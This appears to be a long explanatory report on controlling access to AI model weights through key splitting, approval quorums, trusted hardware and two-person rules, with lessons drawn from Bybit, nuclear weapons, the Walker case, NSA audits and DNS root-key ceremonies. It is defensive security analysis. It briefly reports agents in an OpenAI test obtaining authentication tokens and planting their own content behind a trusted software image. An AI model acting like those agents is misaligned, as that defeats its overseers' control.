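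Separation of duty applies the same idea to a whole task. In Simon and Zurko's example, an employee who both creates and approves purchase orders can approve a phony order and pocket the money. If different people must do the two jobs, the fraud requires at least two conspirators and is much more likely to be discovered. A quorum differs because its members all perform the same step, releasing a key. The rule about who may release the key does not specify who wrote the request, who will copy the weights or who will check afterwards that the copy went to the right place.

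Li and Wang, in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, give an example that closely resembles controlling access to weights. A company wants to share classified documents with business partners, and its security officer decides that at least two managers must be involved. The system designer starts with four steps: a coordinator receives the request, an administrator retrieves the document, an administrator removes sensitive details, and a coordinator sends it. The designer then adds approvals by two different managers before the retrieval, and requires the same coordinator to receive the request and send the document. A split key could enforce the security officer's rule, which concerns only the two managers. The other steps need software that tracks the whole task.

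Simon and Zurko sorted the controls that such software needs into three kinds. Membership controls limit who may hold a role. Activation controls limit when people may act in a role, for instance by stopping anyone from acting in two roles at once. History controls depend on what a person has already done, so someone who prepared a file may not approve it but may approve other files. The distribution of shares is a membership control and is fixed in advance, whereas the other two kinds require a record of what is happening.

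### What the shares leave out

If one person holds two posts, two people can satisfy a rule that appears to require three. Suppose that executive E₁ also serves as a security officer and therefore holds both the officers' share, 4, and her executive share, (1, 8). She and one other executive can then rebuild the key. Li and Wang's algebra for security policies has one symbol for rules that let a single person fill both roles and another for rules that require different people. A dealer can enforce the stricter kind by never giving anyone shares for two roles.

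Simon and Zurko call this strong exclusion and think it too rigid for most organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. The documentation of the device that Nash and Poland studied suggested that small companies could let the manager who chose the duty officers also serve as one. Software can let a person hold both roles but limit her to one per request. But if she holds the shares for both roles, she can use them together outside that software.

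Promotions raise the same problem over time. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only when the executive has made it inaccessible "even to himself", and the company has no way to check this. The company can make the old share useless by splitting the key again. In the worked example, the dealer might replace the shares 4 and 3 with 9 and 9, which add up to 18 and so still give 7 modulo 11. A former officer who adds the old 4 to the new second share gets 13, which gives 2, the wrong key. The executives must still destroy their old shares, so the company also needs a procedure for collecting and wiping old cards.

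A rule against approving one's own request isn't monotone, so no split key can enforce it. Software can enforce it by comparing the requester's name with the approvers'. A company that doesn't want to rely on software can get the same protection by requiring extra approvals. If every request needs approval from both officers and three executives, then at least one officer and two executives, none of them the requester, must have agreed. But this means collecting five approvals even for the many requests that come from people outside the group, and it lets either officer veto any request.

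Recusal, in which a holder with a conflict of interest steps aside, runs into the same limit. A conscientious holder can withhold her share, but if she contributes it anyway, the shares still produce the correct key. Li and Wang show that "two accountants" can mean exactly two accountants and nobody else, two accountants with anyone else who cares to join, or two or more people who are all accountants. Only the second meaning is monotone, so it is the only one a split key can enforce. The other two need a program that records who has taken part and rejects anyone whose participation would break the rule. The program can apply a list of conflicts, but people have to declare them first. When one of the two officers steps aside, the other also gains a veto until the conflict ends.

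Companies often care about the order of approvals. A security officer might be expected to examine a request before any executive sees it, so that the executives' enthusiasm doesn't influence the review. A quorum loses this order because it only combines the approvals, just as adding 4 and 3 gives 7 in either order. Simmons required that a scheme resist any group of insiders too small to meet the quorum, "in whatever order they choose to collude". Approval software can hide the request from the executives until the officer has finished, but it can't keep them from discussing it outside the software.

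Cryptography can enforce one kind of order, in which one party must act before the others can. Simmons described schemes in which even all the holders together can recover nothing until someone sends them a further piece of information. He had military emergencies in mind, where headquarters could distribute the shares in advance and send the short activating message in a crisis. An AI company could give the activating message to its board, so that the holders could not act until the board consented. Once the board had released the message, however, the holders could reuse it for later requests without the board's consent.

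Simmons also mentioned that different activating messages could unlock different secrets from the same shares. This would partly tie an approval to a purpose. The company could encrypt the backup copy, the training copy and the copy for an outside evaluator under three separate keys. The approvers would then know which copy they were releasing, though they still couldn't control what the recipient did with it. If the approval software records a stated purpose, auditors can compare it with the logs afterwards.

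Software can also make an approval expire. A manager who agreed on Monday to a two-hour test may not want that approval to count on Friday, and the software can cancel it after two hours. A key share does not expire, and neither does a key that someone has rebuilt and written down. The company can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but the old key will still open any old copy of the encrypted file.

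Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, intended to create an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. The rule might require filling in a form or explaining the request to a sceptical colleague. A split key creates a minimal opportunity for judgment, because another person has to act. Software that requires a stated reason goes further, but it can't determine whether the reason is true or whether the approver has understood it.

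Neither the key nor the software can ensure that approvers exercise independent judgment. Simmons's *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* calls the list of sufficient groups a "concurrence scheme", but the use of shares doesn't prove that their holders concur. To make independent judgment more likely, the company can choose approvers who report to different managers, draw them at random, give them time to read, let them refuse without explaining themselves to the requester, and test them with planted bad requests. These measures don't guarantee independence, and they all depend on managers who are willing to maintain them.

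Rules enforced by software or procedure bind only the people who use that software or follow that procedure. If holders keep their own shares of the key, they can rebuild it in private and skip the form, the waiting period and the check for conflicts. The company can prevent this only by keeping the shares in hardware that will not combine them unless the other conditions are met.

| Intended check | What a split key can enforce | What software or procedure must supply |
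|---|---|---|
| One officer and two executives agree | The exact combination, through nested splits | An honest dealer and an up-to-date list of holders |
| The safety team can refuse | A minimum number of shares from the team | A way to stop requesters from choosing the easiest approver |
| Different people fill different roles | One role's share per person | Identity checks, and new shares after job changes |
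| Nobody approves their own request | Only a spare approver on every request | A comparison of requester and approvers |
| People with a conflict step aside | Nothing beyond a holder's choice to withhold a share | Declarations of interest, and software that excludes those concerned |
| Reviews happen in a set order | An activating message that must come first | Software that opens each stage in turn |
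| Approval covers one purpose | Separate keys for separate copies | A stated purpose, and audits of later use |
| Approval expires | New shares, if holders destroy the old ones | Time limits, and fresh encryption of the weights |
| The requester gives reasons | Nothing | A required explanation, and someone who checks it |
| Each approver judges independently | Nothing | Separate managers, random selection, time to read and planted tests |

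## What can cryptography guarantee about the use of model weights?

Secret sharing comes with one exact guarantee, and it concerns the key. Let U be a group that the rule does not authorise, and let k and k′ be any two possible keys. Then for every collection of shares s that the group might hold,

Pr(shares of U = s | key is k) = Pr(shares of U = s | key is k′).

The group therefore learns nothing about the key. The equation has no term for the weights, who uses them, or why.

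A thief who has the encrypted file as well as a few shares can test guesses at the key, because almost certainly only one of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible values of a 256-bit key turns several terabytes of scrambled data into a working model. Unlimited computing power would find that key, but a machine that had tried a billion billion keys every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than one part in 10⁴¹ of the possibilities. So although the shares are perfectly secret, the weights are only as safe as the cipher, which in practice is very safe.

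The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a quorum gets the right key. In the earlier two-out-of-three example, with arithmetic modulo 11, the first two holders have the numbers 10 and 2, and the key is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which reduces to 7. Suppose the second holder enters 3 instead of 2. The result is then 17, which reduces to 6, so the first holder gets a useless key. The second holder knows that her number was one too high, so she adds one to the result and is the only one with the true key. Martin Tompa and Heather Woll pointed out this weakness in the 1980s. Holders can catch the false number if they use a scheme that lets them check one another's shares before combining them.

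### What has to be true first

The dealer has to split the key honestly and with real randomness. Suppose a faulty program draws only slopes of 3 or 4. The first holder, whose share is (1, 10), knows the key and the slope add up to 10, so the key must be 7 or 6. That one share eliminates nine of the eleven possible keys, yet it looks exactly like a share from a sound program.

A quorum can control use of the weights only if nobody has another copy of the key or of the readable weights. Extra copies of the weights are hard to rule out because training saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages, and researchers make smaller or retrained versions for experiments. The quorum protects only the files that the company has encrypted under the split key.

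The devices that store the shares must be secure. An attacker who controls an executive's laptop has any share stored on it. If all the holders use the same make of smart card, one flaw could expose every share.

The people named in the rule also have to hold the shares themselves. If an executive leaves his card and PIN with an assistant, the assistant can cast his vote.

### From storage to deletion

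A company can encrypt a finished model and require one security officer and two executives to release the key. Nobody can then read the stored file without them. When they approve a request, a machine combines their shares of the key and briefly holds the whole key. From then on, the shares do not limit what whoever controls the machine can do.

The company then loads the weights into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. According to Corvex (2026), a computing provider that sells a remedy, standard virtualised servers decrypt the weights in the main processor and pass them to the GPU unencrypted, so whoever controls the host machine can inspect them.

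Loading also happens often. If the model runs on 1,000 servers and each restarts once a month, the company needs the key about 33 times a day. It won't summon two executives for every restart, so in practice a program keeps the key and supplies it automatically. The engineers who can change that program or log in to the servers then matter more than the three people who hold shares of the key.

A quorum over the key does not limit what an employee asks the model during inference, when it answers requests, because the employee can use it without touching the key. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the danger from company insiders who can access versions of a model without the public version's guardrails. Researchers often need such versions for testing. A malicious insider could direct one to carry out a large cyberattack,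 or get a well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began during internal use of this kind. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes routine tests of the models' hacking ability, run with certain safeguards off so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Share holders would probably have approved those tests, since measuring dangerous abilities is a good reason to run a model.

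A quorum regains some control when the company wants to delete a model. If all the holders in a blocking set (for example, both officers if the company has two) destroy their shares, and no complete key survives, nobody can open any encrypted copy, even one on a lost backup tape. Copies decrypted earlier remain readable.

| Stage | Who can reach readable weights | What the quorum decides |
|---|---|---|
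| Storage | Nobody, if no unencrypted copy exists | Whether anyone can open the file |
| Key release | Whoever controls the machine that combines the shares | Whether to release the key |
| Loading | Administrators of the servers and of the program that supplies the key | Nothing, unless every load needs a new approval |
| Inference | Administrators of the servers, while other staff can use the model without seeing its weights | Nothing |
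| Deletion | Anyone who kept a decrypted copy | Whether the encrypted copies stay closed for good |

### The model that OpenAI locked away

A quorum works best for a withdrawn model. Nobody needs the model for daily work, so the holders can spend a week deciding on a request. There is also no running copy for an administrator to take.

OpenAI had such a model after the July incident. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal research prototype involved in the breach. RBC-Ukraine's article also mentions an encrypted prototype, which may be the same model, and connects it with events in September.

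According to OpenAI's technical report, by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the family, which had been little used and which staff had missed earlier. OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began to rekey them (encrypt them under new keys).

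The missed checkpoint shows how hard the "no other copy" assumption is to meet, even for a company responding to an emergency with help from outside experts. If OpenAI had split a key over the known checkpoints on 23 July, the quorum would have had no power over the missed one for six days, so a developer has to inventory all copies before splitting the key.

Key shares could also add protection in incidents like this one, in which the agents obtained authentication tokens for the cloud service where OpenAI manages secrets. Whether or not that service held a key to any weights, such tokens would not give access to shares stored on offline cards in several people's safes.

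OpenAI says the lockdown involves encryption, restricted storage and new keys, but doesn't mention a quorum or a number of approvers. It says models return to use one workload at a time, with limits on their environment, network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review. A quorum could decide whether the prototype returns to use, but once it is running, the other limits have to contain it.

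### Tying the key to a program

A company can also control how model weights are used by giving the decryption key only to approved software. This requires a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that runs the software and can prove to outsiders which code it is running, a process called attestation.

OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of computing, proposed a format for such rules in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for builders whose models run on a customer's machines, but a developer could treat its own administrators as the customer. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the exchange:

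1. The program that needs the weights asks a key broker, the server that controls the key, for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor produces a signed statement that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for the reply. The measurement is a fingerprint that changes if the software does. Where the rules require it, the GPU supplies a statement too.
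3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the conditions that the model's builder signed, the broker encrypts the key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The officer and executives who form the quorum can therefore sign the list of acceptable programs once, and the broker can then handle 33 restarts a day without them. The approved program might answer questions through a narrow interface, log each one and have no function for exporting the weights. An administrator who restarts the server gets a working model but no readable copy of the weights. The arrangement fails if one person can edit the list or replace the broker, so the quorum has to control both.

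Every software update also changes the measurement. OPAQUE's chief platform officer notes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a release decision has to survive such updates. If the holders must approve a new version every week, they may stop examining each one closely.

OPAQUE's proposal is at an early stage. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but its public demonstration uses one ordinary process, made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a builder whose system passes them still has to test the actual machines.

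A more basic weakness of the hardware is that a signature from a genuine chip looks the same as one from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type. Corvex advertises its own version of the technique as "a certainty", which the evidence does not support. The weakness matters inside an AI company because the quorum is supposed to restrain data-centre staff, among others, and they can physically reach the machines.

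According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the protection also does not cover flaws in the approved application, attacks that make it unavailable, or network and storage security outside the protected area. If the approved application has a bug that lets a user read the weights, the hardware will still attest that the approved application is running.

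Protected computing adds moderate overhead. Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33 to 38% on Tinfoil's service for interpretability work, the study of a model's internal calculations. Large models run across many chips, so the connections between chips also need protection. The cloud company CoreWeave plans to offer protection that covers processors, GPUs and the links between them on NVIDIA systems due in the last quarter of 2026, but its announcement includes no measurements.

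### Calculating on weights that nobody can read

Cryptography can also keep the weights split while the model runs. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each calculate on their own shares and combine only the results. Suppose one weight is 7, and two parties hold shares of 4 and 3, which add up to 7 modulo 11. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, one party calculates 4 × 5 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11, and the other calculates 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4. Their results add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 5 = 35. Neither party has learned the weight or could have produced the answer alone.

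Each party can thus veto every use of the model, which is far more control than a key quorum offers. The drawback is the amount of communication required. The parties can easily multiply a secret number by a known input, as in the example, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, and a large model multiplies billions of numbers for each word it produces.

Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, producing answers that are also encrypted. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that several parties can share the decryption key and so keep control over how others use the model. A quorum could then decide whether to decrypt each answer. Because the same key would also decrypt the weights, the holders would need to decrypt answers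 jointly without ever rebuilding it.

In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that homomorphic encryption multiplies computation by more than 1,000 and multi-party computation by more than 24, and they ruled out both for training large networks. Those figures are now dated. In 2023, Ye Dong and colleagues presented PUMA, a system that ran a language model with seven billion weights among three parties and took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 100-token answer takes more than eight hours. A hundredfold improvement would reduce that to five minutes, but the model is far smaller than today's best. Companies could perhaps use these methods for a few sensitive calculations, but hardly for daily service.

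Martic and colleagues proposed a more efficient method, model splitting, in which each party keeps some of the model's layers. If Alice and Bob split a model, Alice runs the first layer and sends the result to Bob, who runs the rest. In training, Bob also sends corrections back so that Alice can adjust her layer. Both have to take part whenever the model is run or trained, and the method adds little overhead.

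But part of a model reveals much more than part of a key. Martic and colleagues measured how much by wiping a layer of a trained network, retraining the network to its old performance, and dividing the compute this took by the compute used in the original training. The ratio runs from 0 to 1. If the original training cost $100 million and the ratio is 0.1, Bob can replace Alice's layer for $10 million and no longer needs her consent.

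In tests by Martic and colleagues on image recognition and games, the number of missing weights had little effect on the ratio. Residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers, were easier to complete than networks without them. This is discouraging for language models, which generally use such shortcuts, although the tests did not include any language models. The measured ratios are upper limits, since a thief might find a faster way to retrain.

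### A trial with two vetoes

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested joint control on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the problem the partners wanted to solve. An evaluator may have secret test questions, for example about biological weapons, that it doesn't want to give the developer, and the developer doesn't want to give the evaluator its secret weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluations, argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly.

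The partners put the model and the questions into a trusted execution environment, which ran on an NVIDIA H100 according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side could approve or deny every computation the evaluation needed. The hardware then issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both had approved. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions, and the institute could not read the weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

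Both secrets were stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the biology questions were public too. Beers and Toner conclude that the foundational research is done and that the largest models now need "significant engineering work". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* claims less for the trial. It reports useful feedback on missing security features but does not credit the trial with the central milestone of protecting real secrets.

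That August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it had tested a proprietary model, a Gemini Flash Lite, on confidential questions with OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other groups. Flash Lite models are Google's light, inexpensive ones, so the test addresses the objection about public stand-ins better than the one about size. NIST also plans to evaluate models with OpenMined's software.

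In these evaluations, the approvers work for separate organisations with different interests, unlike colleagues under one chief executive. However, a veto also lets the developer block unwelcome questions. Beers and Toner note that model owners have so far been able to refuse any research proposal under OpenMined's system, and suggest that legislation could require them to accept important ones.

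*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a design study of this kind of evaluation, examines how two organisations with mutual vetoes can still "understand, negotiate, and trust the process". The certificates show which code ran, but not whether the people who approved the code understood it. In a case from finance, that gap led to a loss of about $1.5 billion.

### What the Bybit signers approved

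On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The wallet released funds only after several people had each signed the transaction with their own key. Bybit's staff prepared and viewed transactions through a website run by another company, Safe.

Two security firms that Bybit hired, Sygnia and Verichains, examined the signers' computers. They found that attackers had planted code in Safe's website that altered the transaction during signing. The signers saw a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, but the instruction they signed replaced the program governing the sending wallet and gave the attackers control of it. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems and reported that a clean version of the website's code was back in place about two minutes after the theft. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

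All the signatures were genuine, and the wallet's rule worked as designed. More signers would not have helped if they had relied on the same website.

The signatures were valid only for one exact transaction, but the signers had no readable, independent account of what that transaction would do. Key shares are riskier because a share is the same number whatever the request. If Bybit's signers had typed shares into the altered website, the attackers could have reconstructed the key and used it as often as they liked.

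### Approving a precise request

A company could make each approval valid only for a specific request, which states the checkpoint to decrypt, the machines and program it is for, who asked, and when the request expires. Each approver's own device would display the request without relying on the website that submitted it, then sign a cryptographic hash of it. Protected hardware would hold the decryption key and use it only if enough approvers had signed the same request and that request had not expired.

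This would fix the weakness the Bybit thieves exploited, because a substituted request would either appear on the approvers' devices or fail to match their signatures. It would also prevent anyone from showing the officer one request and the executives another, or from using Monday's approval on Friday. The protection would fail if attackers also controlled the devices, so the company should buy them from more than one supplier.

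However, a description that is easy to read may not be precise enough to approve. "Run the safety evaluation" could refer to many programs. A fingerprint identifies exactly one program, but no human can tell from it what the program does. Approving a program by name is unreliable because the content behind the name can change. During the July incident, agents put their own content behind the name of a trusted software image in one of OpenAI's internal stores, although OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. Approval of the image by name would have covered the agents' content too.

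Someone therefore has to read the program's source code, explain it to the approvers in plain language and confirm that it produces the fingerprint in the request. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could do this because it saw the evaluation code. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is developing ways for researchers to keep their code secret as well, so they can do more sophisticated work with less oversight from the model's owner. The owner would then approve code it could not read, and would need a third party trusted by both sides to inspect it.

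No form of request can guarantee that the stated reason is true or that the approver is paying attention, and some uses can't be spelled out in advance. If a researcher asks for two hours with an unguarded model, the request can specify the model, the machine and the two hours, but not the questions she will think of once she begins. For those questions, the company depends on monitoring the conversation and on someone with the authority to end it.

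## What made the two-person rule work where it was first used?

Under the two-person concept, American nuclear forces put a second person in the room who has the authority to stop the work. Others have since applied versions of the concept to cipher keys, data centres and the key that protects the internet's address system. Each organisation added other measures, which account for much of the difference in how well the rule worked.

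### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The two-person rule is meant to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone person to perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a critical component, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). The rule therefore covers mistakes as well as sabotage. It applies to technicians, guards and crews, but not to a president's decision to use the weapons, which needs nobody else's consent.

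Both members of a team must be certified as reliable, trained for the task and assigned to it. They must know the task's safety and security requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Either member who sees one must step in immediately and then report it. They must keep watch until an authorised team relieves them or they have secured the weapon.

The Air Force marks places where nobody may be alone as "no-lone zones". It is a violation for a lone person in one of them to have had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person touched nothing. Supervisors can therefore learn about lapses before they cause harm.

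The technician beside a weapon watches the work as it happens and knows the procedure well enough to notice a wrong step. An executive who releases a key share after reading a request on a screen is much less able to catch one, because she judges a description of the work before it begins and usually can't see what the engineer does afterwards. However senior she is, she would not qualify as a second person under the Air Force's rule if she couldn't tell a routine backup command from one that sends the weights to an outside server.

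The Air Force also restricts who may form a team. Two people with only interim certification can't work as a pair, and a guard who controls the entrance to a zone can't serve as the second person for someone inside. People with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards, may not join a team that could reach a weapon. An AI company could similarly bar the engineers who maintain its approval software from approving requests.

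The U.S. Air Force's safety rules for intercontinental missiles also require commanders to involve as few people as possible in an operation. The SL5 draft tends to increase that number, because its guarded rooms need many custodians.

### Screening, locks and votes

A second person adds little protection if both are unstable or if either can easily be bribed. The Personnel Reliability Program is supposed to keep such people away from nuclear weapons. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the Defense Department wants people who are dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient, can work in emergencies, and have sound judgment and a positive attitude towards nuclear duty. The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* adds that they need American citizenship and a security clearance, and that the department reinvestigates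 them every five years. Between investigations, supervisors watch for problems such as heavy drinking or a personal crisis, and a commander can suspend someone's certification.

This screening selects for reliability, not independence. A dependable officer with a positive attitude may find it especially hard to contradict a superior. An AI company that copied the criteria would get more reliable approvers but would still have to protect their freedom to refuse.

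The Air Force uses physical safeguards as well as people. One way it protects stored components is to put two padlocks on every entrance and ensure that no one person can open both, or to use a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Staff in a control room elsewhere monitor motion detectors. During some maintenance at missile sites, a team secures a door with a numbered seal and confirms the number with someone off site when attaching and breaking the seal. The Air Force issues these seals daily and doesn't allow spares on site, so an intruder can't break one and replace it unnoticed.

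Two people on the same base can still conspire, and coded locks guard against that. In 1960 a group of American congressmen and advisers visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the group, was alarmed that the American control over one such aircraft amounted to a young sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links, which are coded locks built into the weapon or its launcher, on weapons in Europe. The people who handle the weapon don't have the code until higher command sends it, so a sentry and a pilot who agree to misuse the bomb still can't unlock it.

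In secret-sharing terms, the locks put a required share in a different compartment, so pressure that affects everyone at the base does not reach it. The activating messages described by Simmons, who worked at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, follow the same pattern.

Each Minuteman launch control centre has a crew of two, who must turn their keys at nearly the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. Together, the two keys cast one vote. A squadron has five centres, and a prompt launch requires votes from two of them, so it takes four people in two places. A single vote starts a delay, during which the other crews can cancel that vote.

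With five crews, ten pairs could provide the two votes, and a dealer could reproduce them with nested splits. Shares can't reproduce the power to cancel, so a company that wanted any officer to be able to stop a release others had begun would need a waiting period enforced by hardware or software.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes on Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, because its commanders worried more about delays in a war than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force later denied it. If Blair was right, the locks gave no protection, and nobody could have learned that from the rules. The Air Force does look for weaknesses in its own controls. Its *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) governs formal studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen.

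### Keys that spies can copy

Protecting cipher keys is more like protecting AI model weights, because a thief can copy either and leave the original in place. The US Navy's cipher machines used keying material, such as printed lists of settings, that changed at regular intervals. Anyone who had the settings and knew how the machine worked could read the messages.

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. For part of that time he was a custodian of such material in Norfolk, Virginia, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), so he was copying keys he was responsible for protecting. After retiring, he continued the spying through Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still in the Navy, and he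 also recruited his brother and his son. The FBI arrested all four in 1985. By then the spying had lasted about 18 years and had earned Walker an estimated $1 million. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that it had given Moscow access to data on weapons and sensors, naval tactics and the readiness of American forces, according to USNI News (2014).

The rule that would have hindered Walker is called two-person integrity. The American government defines it as requiring at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the protected keying material, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. As with nuclear weapons, the second person must therefore understand the task.

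The evidence that the Navy adopted the rule because of Walker is weaker than the story's popularity suggests. In a 2005 comment on the blog Schneier on Security, a veteran who signed as Boyd recalled that cryptographic material required two-person control after Walker's arrest. He called the result "a scheduling nightmare", with everyone divided into two groups. His account fits the dates, but it is one man's memory of events twenty years earlier.

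Two-person integrity would have prevented Walker from photographing key lists alone. He would have needed a partner at each posting. He did recruit people, but he chose a friend and relatives rather than whoever was on duty with him.

The Navy's keys also expired, so Walker had to keep stealing new ones for the Soviets to read current messages, and each theft gave the Navy another chance to catch him. AI companies lack this advantage because a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once.

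### What the NSA promised and what auditors found

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with system administrator access to National Security Agency (NSA) networks, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. The NSA responded with 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives. It promised that two people would have to be present for certain sensitive work, as emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016) mentions. The corresponding initiative called for two-person access controls over data centres and machine rooms.

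Two years later the NSA told the intelligence committees of Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 initiatives. Congress had the Defense Department's inspector general check, and the resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers the seven that auditors considered most important for controlling powerful accounts. The NSA had effectively implemented two of them, partly implemented two others, including the two-person control, and not effectively implemented the remaining three.

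The auditors visited four sites, three run by the NSA and one at a university laboratory. They reviewed the entry logs, interviewed managers and tried to get into the server racks. They found unlocked racks at three of the four sites. The agency also had no guidance on key management. So two people might enter a room together, as the rule required, and either could then open a rack that should have been locked.

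The NSA's related controls also had weaknesses. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency didn't know how many people had privileged access before the reforms, because it had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had. The agency revoked many people's access, made them reapply, and reported a reduction in privileged users, but their number then rose steadily. It also hadn't fully deployed technology to monitor what these users did, and it had sometimes reported initiatives as complete when they were only partly done.

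The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and considered the result "a good news story". Its claim about speed was fair, since it was changing a vast network while still using it. But a two-person rule for rooms is an odd response to Snowden, who took his documents through computer systems he was allowed to log in to. Even if fully implemented, the rule would have needed to work alongside monitoring, which the auditors also found incomplete.

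The most useful part of this history for an AI company is that outsiders tested the controls. A company could give auditors an ordinary employee's or administrator's account and ask them to try to reach a decoy weights file without a second person.

### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To stop attackers from substituting false addresses, its operators sign the records cryptographically, and the chain of signatures starts from a single key, the root zone's key signing key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, keeps this key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the IANA functions. Unlike the military, ICANN has to convince people around the world that nobody has misused the key, even though they have no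 reason to trust ICANN.

The key sits inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it, at two sites in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outsiders meet for a ceremony in which the key signs the shorter-lived keys in daily use. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two separate thresholds:

| Task | Holders | Who can do it | Who can block it |
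|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the device for a ceremony | Seven crypto officers for each site | Any three | Any five |
| Recover the backup after a disaster | Seven recovery key share holders | Any five | Any three |

The lower number suits a job that has to happen on schedule, even if several officers are ill or can't travel. IANA can require more people for the backup because the holders may never need it.

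All 21 holders must come from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. They are volunteers, though they can claim travel support. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they go through background checks and IANA publishes their names and countries of residence. IANA uses a practical version of the rotation that NIST recommends. Officers who have served for more than five years may have to retire, but IANA replaces at most one at each regular ceremony to preserve experience.

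The smart cards that activate the signing device stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each crypto officer keeps only a metal key to one box. Opening a box takes both the officer's key and the ceremony administrator's, according to a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. The boxes are in one safe and the signing device is in another, and a different staff member opens each. Two designated people are needed to open the room that contains both safes, according to a presentation by RIPE NCC (2020), a regional internet registry. Losing a key therefore doesn't mean losing a share, and a thief who stole three keys would still need access to the building and its staff to get the cards.

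The policy also sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it. This resembles the story about the eight zeros, but here nobody claims that the code protects anything. The security comes from the boxes, the safes and the people watching.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least 13 attendees, most with different jobs. The administrator carries out a script, and an internal witness checks each action against it and records every deviation. An outside auditor also attends. The three officers must stay while the device is active, and afterwards they vouch to the wider internet community for what they saw. Members of the public can apply to watch. IANA broadcasts ceremonies live and publishes the scripts, logs and photographs, so an expert who wasn't there can check the work.

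In February 2020, the day before a signing ceremony, staff found that the lock on one of the safes was malfunctioning. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, which took two days instead of a few hours, according to a participant's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The safeguard itself delayed the signing by three days, with no attack involved.

Then the pandemic made it impossible for the officers to travel to the April ceremony. IANA drew up fallback options, including a ceremony with only staff present. Staff could use three officers' credentials by having the officers send in their keys or by drilling open their boxes. Sergey Myasoedov replied to IANA's proposal on a mailing list, objecting that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model (Myasoedov, 2020).

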